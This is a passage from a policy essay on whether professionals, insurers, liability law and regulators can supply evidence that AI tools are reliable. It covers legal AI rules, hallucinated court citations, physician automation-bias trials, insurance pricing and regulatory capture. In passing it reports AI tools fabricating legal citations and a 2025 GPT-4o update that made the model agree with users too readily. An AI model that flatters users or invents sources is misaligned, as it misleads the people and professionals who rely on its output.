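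The eye tool fits this model fairly well. Its developer can tell the clinic how often the tool misses disease and which cameras it works with, and patients can get a reading only through the clinic. The chatbot doesn't fit, because anyone can use it without a doctor. Even a professional intermediary needs information like that on a drug label, which lists known side effects and often how common they are.

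### What New York asks of its lawyers

Williams, who works for a New York appellate court, examined whether lawyers have this kind of information. He analysed ten items that bind or guide people in the state's courts:

- the professional rule on competence
- the courts' 2026 rule on AI in filings, known as Part 161
- the courts' interim AI policy for judges and staff
- an annual report from the courts' advisory committee on AI
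- the state bar's task force report, access-to-justice report and ethics guidelines
- ethics opinions from the American Bar Association and the New York City Bar
- training materials for lawyers

Together, they require a lawyer to understand a tool's capabilities and limits, verify its output as thoroughly as the tool and the task call for, and review the document before filing it. Part 161 includes a model rule that judges may adopt, under which signing a filing certifies that the review took place. The American Bar Association's opinion allows less verification if earlier testing gives the lawyer a reasonable basis for relying on the tool.

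To follow these instructions sensibly, a lawyer would need to know how often the tool fails at a particular task, how serious the failures are and how likely she is to notice them. Williams found that existing studies measure only how often particular tools fail, and only at one point in time. One study found that commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers to 17–33% of queries. A lawyer can't tell from that range how often the current version of her own tool will misstate a case.

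The New York documents acknowledge the lack of evidence about tools' reliability but don't supply it. The training materials tell lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known error rate. The state bar's ethics guidelines tell lawyers to vet tools for reliability, while conceding that independent studies and benchmarks are unavailable.

Williams argues that legal institutions substitute process for the missing evidence. They require written policies, staff training and human review, or recommend small pilots, local measurements and advice from specialists. Policies produce no evidence, and pilots produce some that usually nobody shares and that soon goes out of date. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 case in Mississippi, a law firm required its lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of them still filed hallucinated material. The court ordered that lawyer to attend training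 courses. Official approval can be just as uninformative. When the New York courts' technology division approves a tool for staff, it vouches that the product is technologically safe, not that it suits any particular legal task.

Williams concludes that evaluating AI falls to those least able to do it. Under the guidance, legal aid organisations should track their own error rates, even though they are short of money. At least one judge has improvised reliability experiments while deciding a case. People who represent themselves have the same duties as lawyers when they sign a filing, though judges seem to enforce them less strictly. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reported that New York judges had dealt with false material in at least 13 cases in a year, six of them involving people without lawyers, and were not imposing large fines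 on the non-lawyers. This leniency does not make it easier for them to check AI output.

Williams studied what the documents require of lawyers, not how well lawyers meet those requirements. His analysis shows that a lawyer can comply with every rule without knowing how reliable her tool is, but it doesn't show how many errors she misses.

### What review catches

Williams uses the term "errors of commission" for mistakes that appear in the output, such as a fabricated citation or a misstated ruling. A reviewer can check these against the record. But a reviewer can find errors of omission, such as a missing controlling case, only by redoing the research, so Williams thinks that reviewing the output can't fulfil the lawyer's duty even in principle.

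Errors of commission also vary in how much expertise it takes to catch them, and the errors that are hardest to see need a lawyer's expertise most. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) matches common mistakes to the checks that catch them. Anyone can use a free search tool to find out whether a case exists, but someone has to read the case carefully to tell whether it supports the argument. A citator, a service that tracks what later courts did with a decision, shows whether the case is still good law. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case can spot a needless concession or a strong argument that the AI dropped. Hicks notes that even the best models make these last mistakes and that the results can look like ordinary legal writing.

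The best-known count of AI errors in court, Damien Charlotin's public database *AI Hallucination Cases*, consists mainly of fabrications. It listed 1,455 court decisions on 17 May 2026. By 23 November the total was 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). According to Hicks, more than 800 of the cases involve licensed lawyers. With some exceptions, the database includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. As Charlotin said in *AI ‘hallucinations’ are a growing problem for the legal profession* (Hiltzik, 2025), "I can only cover cases where people got caught."

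The number of cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, though Charlotin may still add cases from those months. Robert reports that Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem. He may be right about fabrications, but the database can't show whether omissions are falling too, because an opposing lawyer has good reason to expose a fake case but little reason to mention a good argument that the other side's brief left out.

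### Doctors given wrong advice

Researchers can measure how often professionals miss errors by deliberately giving them wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own careful judgement. In the trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan were randomly assigned to two groups, and both diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For one group, the researchers planted errors in three of the six pieces of advice. That group scored 73.3% and the other 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. All the doctors had taken 20 hours of training in AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically.

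In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used mistakes that an AI tool made on its own. They asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, saw the tool's answer and its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and then answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

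In 48 cases, the physician began with the right answer and the tool gave a wrong one. When she thought none of the citations supported the tool's answer, she kept her own in 23 of 25 cases. When she thought at least one did, she kept her own in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and physicians already persuaded by the tool may have judged its sources more generously. But the result suggests that reading the sources protects a professional only when the sources expose the error.

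The tool was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%, calculated from Chanda and colleagues' figures), while the physicians' final answers were right in 608 (82.6%). The physicians did better with the tool than alone, but would have done better still by accepting all its answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial with a similar result, in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses but doctors using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. However, written questions put doctors at a disadvantage, because doctors can't examine the patient or ask for missing information.

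*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used cases closer to practice, based on real requests for advice that doctors had sent to specialists. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors in the AI systems' recommendations, so a doctor reviewing this advice mostly needs to notice what is missing. In a randomised study, 101 US generalist physicians wrote better treatment plans with AI than with conventional resources. But they often left out good suggestions the AI had made, and they scored lower than many AI systems alone. Wu and colleagues calculated that adding those suggestions to the physicians' plans would have produced better results than either the physicians or the AI achieved separately.

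This suggests that the physicians had thought of useful steps the AI had missed. A professional can catch some omissions if she makes her own plan first and then compares it with the AI's. This doesn't refute Williams, because making a separate plan repeats part of the work and uses up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports more reassuring results from a randomised trial. Pathologists became less accurate after seeing AI output in only 0.6% of observations, and they adopted a wrong AI answer in 0.2%. But these are percentages of all observations, including those in which the AI was right. If the AI was rarely wrong, the pathologists could have accepted a large share of its mistakes and still produced low figures.

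Experience offers some protection against wrong AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced radiologists were correct about 80% of the time and the most experienced 82%. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to about 20% and 46%, so even the most experienced gave the wrong answer more than half the time.

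### Testing a tool on the hospital's own patients

A hospital can take some of this burden off its doctors by testing a tool on its own patients, a process called local validation. Staff run the tool on past cases with known outcomes, or on current cases without showing clinicians the results. They then compare its errors across groups of patients and keep monitoring it once clinicians use it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of this kind at the University of Michigan. The test covered a widely used tool that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool missed 67% of patients with sepsis even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. A doctor on the ward would have noticed the false alarms but could hardly have calculated how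 many cases the tool missed.

Many hospitals don't do this testing. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey and found that 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had evaluated accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated bias. Hospitals were more likely to have done these evaluations if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or had built their own models. This suggests that a lack of money and staff is part of the obstacle, but the survey gives only a rough idea of how many hospitals have enough staff, because a hospital that had made a single small check could also answer yes.

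Even a hospital with enough staff may learn little from a small test. Suppose one in ten of the eye clinic's patients has disease and the tool raises no false alarms. The clinic re-examines 300 patients whom the tool cleared and finds no disease. By the rule of three, it can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of cleared patients have disease. But among 1,000 patients, the tool could still miss about nine of the 100 who have it. Specialists examine only the patients the tool refers, so daily use would reveal any false alarms but not the missed cases.

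### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that people who supervise automated systems may take the blame for failures they could do little to prevent. She compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because they absorb blame and so protect the technology and its makers. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447. In both cases, attention focused on the operators' mistakes, although confusing instruments and automation had contributed.

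Professionals who use AI could also struggle to judge when to trust it. Wu and colleagues note that developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it, although the models can't reliably signal when they are uncertain. A doctor with a queue of scans and a tool that is usually right will probably miss some of its errors and sign reports that contain them.

But not every professional who takes the blame for an AI error is in a moral crumple zone. According to the think tank AEI, a federal judge sanctioned a lawyer in 2025 for permitting motions that cited eight cases invented by his firm's own AI platform. A Massachusetts judge later cited the episode when refusing to let him appear in another case. The firm shared responsibility for the tool, but anyone could have discovered the error by looking up the cases. Elish's criticism applies better to a lawyer who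 checks every citation but misses an omission that neither the draft nor the tool's documentation could have alerted her to.

Defenders of professionals can reply that a profession can pool evidence that none of its members could gather alone. Williams gives a successful example, technology-assisted review, in which software sorts a fixed collection of documents by relevance to a lawsuit. Lawyers can check a sample by hand to estimate how many relevant documents the software missed. Courts have accepted this method for over a decade. Computing researchers and lawyers developed the evidence together, and Williams doubts that lawyers could have produced it by trying tools in their own offices.

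Omissions are harder to measure in legal drafts or medical advice, because there is no fixed collection to sample from. Wu and colleagues' method partly solves this problem. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions across 100 cases, so the researchers could count an omission whenever a system left out an action the panel considered appropriate. A profession can therefore measure omissions if its experts first agree on what a good answer should contain. Lawyers would find it harder to agree when the right argument depends on strategy.

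Shared evidence can contain AI errors. CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* describes an audit of millions of biomedical papers that found more than 4,000 references to nonexistent research in nearly 3,000 of them. Those papers are a tiny share of the total, but the audit's lead author warned that the fake references could end up in the guidelines doctors follow.

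Pooling evidence also doesn't give individual professionals more control. Knowing that a tool misses one case in 20 won't help a doctor if her hospital gives her ten seconds per scan or expects her to justify every disagreement with the tool.

### A judgement or a signature

The test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed for warranted trust also works for a professional's approval of an AI tool's output. The test is whether she would reject more of the output if the tool got worse. If she would sign anyway, her signature shows who is responsible but not whether the output is right.

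Even judges sometimes issue documents that nobody has properly checked. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Mississippi issued an order containing a non-existent appellate decision, invented legislative text and statements from made-up people. A law clerk had used generative AI, and the judge described the errors as clerical. In October 2026, an appeals court sent the case to another judge.

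Substantive checking of AI output doesn't always require a professional licence. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) draw on 2023 interviews with 27 workers at small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria to describe "release work", which means making an AI draft defensible before a client sees it. The workers checked drafts against the standards of their field, looked for real sources when the AI's references failed, and kept some decisions for themselves. Professional training matters more when the reviewer has to notice what a draft has left out.

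A professional adds warrant when she has the knowledge and time to find errors, some evidence of where the tool tends to fail, and the freedom to reject its output. To catch what the tool misses, she also has to do some of the work without it. An eye specialist might study each scan before seeing the tool's report, in a clinic that regularly re-examines some of the patients the tool cleared. Another might sign 60 reports at the end of the day without opening the images. The second specialist's patients have someone to hold responsible for a mistake, but their results are no more likely to be right than if the tool had sent them directly.

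## Liability and insurance as sources of warrant

Liability for mistakes can improve an AI tool's output if the prospect of paying changes what people do beforehand. If the developer of the eye tool must compensate patients whose disease the tool misses, better testing may cost less than the claims. If the clinic must pay, it has a reason to buy a better tool or re-examine some of the scans.

How much a clinic or manufacturer will spend on precautions depends partly on the legal rule. Under negligence, a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes apply the Hand formula, under which a defendant should have taken any precaution that cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose re-examining scans would cost a clinic €20,000 a year and reduce the chance of a €300,000 injury by ten percentage points. The expected saving is €30,000, so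 the clinic is negligent if it doesn't re-examine them. Under strict liability, even a very careful manufacturer pays for harm caused by its defective product.

Firms that could owe large damages usually buy liability insurance. Being insured weakens their incentive to take care, a problem known as moral hazard. But the insurer saves money whenever a customer avoids a claim, so it has a reason to inspect the tool, require precautions as a condition of coverage and charge more for riskier products. *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, a law review article, sorts insurers' methods into seven categories and treats them as a form of regulation.

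None of this works unless somebody is liable, because a developer that never has to compensate patients has nothing to insure. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, made the same point about the need for liability against the suggestion that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they cause.

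### What a premium can reveal

A premium is evidence of reliability only if it would rise when the system got worse. Suppose two eye tools each read 100,000 scans a year. The reliable one leads to two successful claims a year and the unreliable one to eight, at €100,000 each. If a fifth of the premium goes on expenses and profit, the insurer has to charge:

Premium = expected claims ÷ (1 − 0.2)

An insurer that can tell the tools apart charges €250,000 for the reliable one and €1 million for the unreliable one, and a hospital could learn from those prices how much the tools differ in risk. An insurer that can't tell them apart has to charge €625,000 for each, so the hospital learns nothing about the difference. The developer of the reliable tool expects only €200,000 in claims, so it may go without cover. That leaves the insurer with only the unreliable tool, for which it has to charge €1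 million. Insurers call this adverse selection, and it is the lemons problem with the insurer as the buyer.

To price each system separately, an insurer needs data on losses. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues warn that AI changes so fast that such data will go out of date within months. They want insurers to rely on repeated tests of each customer's system as well. Early nuclear insurers also had little data, but they put the risk of a serious accident at about one in 400 reactor-years, which a later study found to be of the right order of magnitude. A government report of the time estimated one in 20,000. However, those insurers sent engineers to inspect a small number of plants, whereas a chatbot's developer may release several versions before the policy comes up for renewal.

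The developer must also bear part of each loss. If insurance covers every claim in full at a fixed premium, the developer saves nothing on claims by fixing a fault before renewal. With a deductible of €50,000 per claim, the developer of the unreliable tool would pay €400,000 a year itself, and could save €300,000 of that by making its tool as good as its rival's. Accepting a large deductible is also some evidence of quality, because a deductible costs the developer less when its product is good.

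Even an accurate premium measures expected payouts, not errors. A tool that harms many people will be cheap to insure if few of them find out or can prove what happened. Outsiders may also struggle to interpret a firm's insurance cover. Baharad (2024), in *Reliability Insurance*, asks whether cover points to moral hazard (the firm can be careless because the insurer will pay) or to governance (the insurer monitors the firm).

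### The case for insurers as regulators

Omri Ben-Shahar, who criticised mandated disclosure with Carl Schneider, also helped make the case for insurers as regulators. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argued that in some areas insurers are better than governments at gathering the information needed to set safety standards and check conduct. The law could then confine itself to simple rules of absolute liability or no liability. A condensed version, the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, adds that government regulators aren't paid for performance. An insurer loses money if it overlooks a useful precaution and may lose customers if it demands a useless one.

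Underwriters Laboratories is the classic example. Property insurers founded it in 1894 because electrical equipment was causing a new kind of fire. It wrote standards, tested products against them and put its mark on those that passed. No law required the mark, but according to Trout and colleagues it became a practical test of whether a product was insurable, and electrical codes later required certification by approved bodies like it. In 1996 the organisation issued a standard for a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking, and the US electrical code required such devices three years later. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though wiring and appliances also changed in many other ways.

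Anaesthesia is a closer comparison for medical AI. From the 1980s, American malpractice insurers shared confidential claims with the anaesthesiologists' professional society, which used them to develop safer practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15–25% for doctors who adopted these practices. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Better drugs and monitors surely contributed, but the insurers supplied evidence that no single doctor could have collected.

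Sceptics accept that insurers work against moral hazard, but this mostly restores a motive that insurance weakened, so insured firms won't necessarily be safer than uninsured ones. An insurer can protect itself by raising its price, lowering its limits or refusing cover, without making anybody safer. It also has little reason to pay for safety research that would help its competitors just as much.

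Sceptics of liability and insurance take their main evidence from cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, use it to argue that holding developers responsible for all harm may not be the best way to promote safety. Trout and colleagues are more hopeful about insurance but describe much the same failures. Cyber insurers kept their loss data to themselves for years, and the large ones did not form a partnership to share it until 2021. When competition was fierce, insurers had little leverage to demand precautions. For insured businesses, insurance pays only 28% of the losses from an average breach. Insurers have also sometimes helped customers hide information that could be used against them in lawsuits, which keeps others from learning what went wrong.

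Insurers have had some success in improving security. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits their concern about cyberattacks with making multi-factor authentication, in which users confirm a login by a second method, a standard precaution. Trout and colleagues think that if insurers had required it earlier, they could have lessened the surge in ransomware that drove up premiums in 2020 and 2021.

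Electrical fires were easier to insure against than most AI failures will be. A fire is hard to miss, investigators can often trace it to an appliance, and a toaster doesn't change after it passes its test. A chatbot's advice about chest pain may do harm that nobody connects with it, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time anyone looks.

### A thousand policies and one model

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies to firms that use AI, and each has a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. The expected annual loss is $10 million. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation (roughly how far a typical year falls from the average) is about $3 million, and a fund of $20 million would cover the claims in more than 99% of years.

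Now suppose that all 1,000 firms use the same model, which either fails everywhere or nowhere. The expected loss is still $10 million, but it now consists of a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. The same fund would pay two cents on the dollar. Between these extremes, the standard deviation depends on ρ, the correlation between any two policies' losses:

Standard deviation = $1 million × √(np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ])

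Here n is the number of policies and p is the chance of a loss on each.

| Correlation between policies | Expected loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | $10 million | $3.1 million |
| 0.01 | $10 million | $10.4 million |
| 0.1 | $10 million | $31.6 million |
| 1 (one shared failure) | $10 million | $99.5 million |

A correlation of just 0.01 between failures more than triples the standard deviation. Selling more policies helps when failures are independent, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. But if every policy depends on the same model, each sale increases the loss that a single failure could cause.

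Correlation also makes the premium a less accurate measure of reliability. Suppose an insurer pays 5% a year to keep capital in reserve. If failures are independent, it needs about $10 million beyond the expected loss, which adds $500 to a basic premium of $10,000. If all the systems share one failure, it needs $990 million, which adds $49,500. The second premium is almost six times the first, although each system is just as likely to fail. Correlation also makes the insurer's loss data less informative. By the rule of three, a year without claims on 1,000 independent policies would rule out an annual failure rate above about 0.3%, but if all the policies share one failure, that year counts as a single trial.

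Real portfolios fall somewhere in between. Trout and colleagues report that three companies' models account for over 80% of business use, but that each company offers several models and most application developers keep a backup from another supplier. A backup helps in an outage, but nobody switches to it because of a wrong answer that looks right. In 2025 OpenAI made an update to GPT-4o that no clinic or business relying on the model had chosen, and reversed it a week later because it had made the model agree with users too readily.

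Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, one of Trout's co-authors, told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. He worried that a fault in a widely used model could set off thousands of claims at once. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses caused by the underlying model, including its hallucinations. This protects the insurer, but a business with AI insurance could then be uninsured for those losses. Without detailed logs, it may also be impossible to tell whether the model or the business's setup caused a mistake.

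### Exclusions and specialist cover

Most insurance for AI failures still comes from policies that don't mention AI. Trout and colleagues estimated that, as of March 2026, such policies held over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks on their own. Law firm Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) says that these policies still cover many AI losses, but advises businesses to check their coverage at each renewal. Insurers who haven't asked about AI can't have based premiums on which system a customer uses, so this coverage is almost no evidence that a system is reliable.

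Insurers have begun to remove generative AI from liability coverage. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard exclusions for it to commercial general liability policies, which cover businesses against ordinary claims from the public. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. A second excludes only personal and advertising injury, such as defamation, and a third concerns products and completed work. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports that Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Berkshire Hathaway and W.R. Berkley had all filed to use these forms or their own versions by April. A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by the middle of the year. This figure doesn't count policies or customers, and AIG had told one regulator that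 it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Still, in November the trade press described AI exclusions as spreading to professional policies too (Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*).

The standard definition covers any system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including text. The eye tool produces a line of text, so an insurer might argue that the definition covers even this narrow tool. More importantly, the exclusion applies equally to well-tested and carelessly built systems. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) calls this "regulating by withdrawal", because insurers remove cover instead of setting standards that systems could meet to earn it. State regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests for exclusions.

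Specialist insurers sell some cover for hallucinations, data leaks and similar failures. Trout and colleagues put the highest limits at $50 million and describe the products as expensive, scarce and often narrow. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in August that no admitted product (one from a state-licensed insurer) replaced the cover that the exclusions remove.

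AIUC-1, a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is designed to support such insurance. To be certified, a business must have specific safeguards against hallucinations and meet set scores in tests that outsiders repeat every quarter. This goes well beyond ISO/IEC 42001, which sets no such scores. But AIUC-1 has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models. Trout and two of his co-authors work for the company that maintains AIUC-1, so their account is good evidence of what the standard requires, but not of whether certified systems cause fewer losses.

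Public claims data could settle that, but little exists. Trout and colleagues cite about 800 AI-related suits by US consumers in 2025, up 140% from the year before, but use of AI also rose quickly. From 2023 to 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's own index of incidents roughly doubled each year while its index of use grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. The report acknowledges that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions, and public incidents are not insurance claims. It recommends that regulators require insurers to publish the premiums and losses on their AI policies.

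### Who is liable for a chatbot's harm

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) will make product liability claims easier. It replaces rules from 1985, and member countries must apply it from 9 December 2026. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026) explains that software counts as a product however the seller supplies it, including over the internet, and that AI providers count as manufacturers. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and a link between them, but not carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if it refuses. If an update or the lack of a safety update caused a defect, the developer can't escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale.

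The directive fits AI better than the old law in other ways. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) notes that courts will consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it is defective, and that compensation covers medically recognised psychological harm. The rules apply only to products that go on the market after the deadline, so the old and new law will both apply for about ten years. Countries are implementing the directive at different speeds. Germany published its new act in October, while Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) described Spain as still at an early stage.

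Suppose the chatbot tells the woman to wait until morning and she has a heart attack. She would have to show that the chatbot was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that without its advice she would have gone to hospital. The developer might argue that the advice was information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product, rather than a defect in the software. Courts haven't yet decided when that argument holds.

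In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove claims based on fault, including against businesses that use AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October, while the centre-right said the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Italy has acted alone, with a decree in force since 30 September under which people harmed by AI can benefit from a presumption of causation and sue the liability insurer directly (Mondaq, *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*).

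American law is less settled. Software companies disclaim liability in their terms of service. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that courts stopped accepting such disclaimers for physical products decades ago but have not done the same for software. Families are now testing in court how well this protects chatbot companies. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son formed an attachment to a companion chatbot and killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims about the app's design to proceed. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over ChatGPT's alleged part in his suicide.

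Legislators have mostly avoided broad liability. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have made some developers liable for harm from their models. A year later he signed SB 53, which instead makes large developers report risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) contrast the two bills in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. A narrower California law, SB 243, lets people sue companion chatbot operators who break its safety rules. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act, introduced in September 2025, would let people bring federal product liability claims over AI systems.

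### Compensation in place of assurance

Liability depends on the victim noticing the harm, tracing it to the AI system and proving it, and the objection from feedback suggests that users often can't do this. Suppose bad advice from a chatbot does €100,000 of harm, but only one injured user in ten sues and wins. The developer expects to pay €10,000 per injury, so it will reject a safeguard that costs €15,000 for each injury prevented, even though the safeguard would leave society €85,000 better off. Rules on disclosure and presumptions of causation reduce this gap, but only for people who already suspect that the chatbot harmed them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that because insurance follows tort law, it also works poorly when harms are diffuse, take a long time to appear or have unclear causes.

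Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that once damages exceed a developer's assets and insurance, the developer has no financial reason to prevent greater harm, and proposes punitive damages as a remedy. A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI acknowledges that liability is also a poor way to pay for safety research that benefits every developer.

Compensation can replace much of the need for assurance when the loss is purely financial and easy to prove. Air Canada had to honour a discount for bereaved passengers that its chatbot had invented. This left the passenger roughly as well off as if the chatbot had been right, apart from the trouble of bringing a claim. No payment would do the same for a patient who lost her sight because the eye tool missed her disease. Yet the new European directive compensates injuries, not purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes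 that the directive won't cover money lost through an AI agent, and that JPMorgan leaves such losses with the customer.

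## The case against relying on institutions: capture, paternalism and public distrust

Regulators, certifiers and insurers can protect AI users only if they act in users' interests when users aren't watching. Critics argue that these institutions come to serve the companies they oversee, that they keep useful tools from people who need them, and that the public no longer trusts them enough for their approval to mean much.

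### How an industry can capture its regulator

The classic statement of the first objection, capture, is economist George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). Governments can prohibit, compel, tax and subsidise, so every industry has a reason to want that power used in its favour. Stigler concluded that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, though readers now identify the article with that idea.

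Companies can capture a regulator without bribing anyone. Suppose a weaker testing rule would save each of five AI developers €20 million and cost each of 100 million users €3. Users would lose €300 million in total, three times what the developers would gain. But each developer could sensibly spend millions on lobbying for the rule, while hardly any user would give up an afternoon to save €3. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

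A captured regulator may be too strict or too lenient. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes economist Sam Peltzman's view that the cost of drug approval favours large, established firms over small innovators, even if the rules improve health on balance. Similarly, a company with an approved eye tool might welcome demanding tests for newcomers. In AI policy, experts more often fear leniency. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with specialists in government, research and civil society, most of whom worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none.

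### What it takes to show capture

Critics often infer capture from a policy they dislike. Engstrom (2013) warned that people can present virtually any policy as serving the public interest, which makes the accusation easy to make and hard to test. Carpenter and Moss (2013) therefore proposed a stricter definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, under which regulation is captured only if it repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". An accuser has to state what the public interest required and show that the rules departed from it and that the industry caused the departure. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket using statutes as the standard, so that capture would mean steering a regulator away from what the legislature intended.

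Moss and Carpenter distinguished strong capture, in which regulation does more harm than good, from weak capture, in which it still does some good on balance but less than it could. They thought that most regulatory systems, perhaps all, are weakly captured, and suspected that strong capture is far less common. Under strong capture, people may be better off without the regulator, whereas weak capture is a reason to repair it.

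Research on AI policy has documented plenty of influence but has not met this test. Experts named agenda-setting as a channel of industry influence in 15 of Wei and colleagues' 17 interviews, and direct advocacy in 13. The number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. Yet most interviewees did not think that companies had captured American policy on general-purpose AI. They also named 14 goals for regulation, so they would have struggled to agree on what counted as a departure from the public interest. The interviews date from early 2024, before most current rules and agreements existed.

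Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, reached a more alarming conclusion. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles, mostly about the negotiation of the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. Their examples of influence include a former French digital minister who became an adviser and shareholder at the AI company Mistral. But many of the instances are arguments, such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation. A company that makes this argument is trying to influence policy, but an article reporting it doesn't show that any rule changed as a result. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

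*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence against one form of capture, in which companies swamp regulators with technical information. The study analysed 2,664 comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. This finding doesn't show whom the agencies listened to. Earlier research that the paper cites found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. Companies can also make their case in private meetings, which an analysis of public comments would miss.

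Defenders of institutions can accept much of this and ask what the alternative is. If no regulator or certifier examines the eye tool, the woman depends on what its developer tells her, and the developer has a larger stake in her confidence than any regulator does. The same conflict of interest affects interface aids, because the developer designs them.

Another response is to move oversight away from a single regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would attract pressure from many special interests besides the AI companies. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, proposed that governments set the goals and license private regulators, which would compete to find the best ways to meet them. AI companies would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. Competition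 could produce better tests than a government agency would devise, but it could also reward the most lenient regulator unless the government catches it and withdraws its licence.

### The Gujarat experiment

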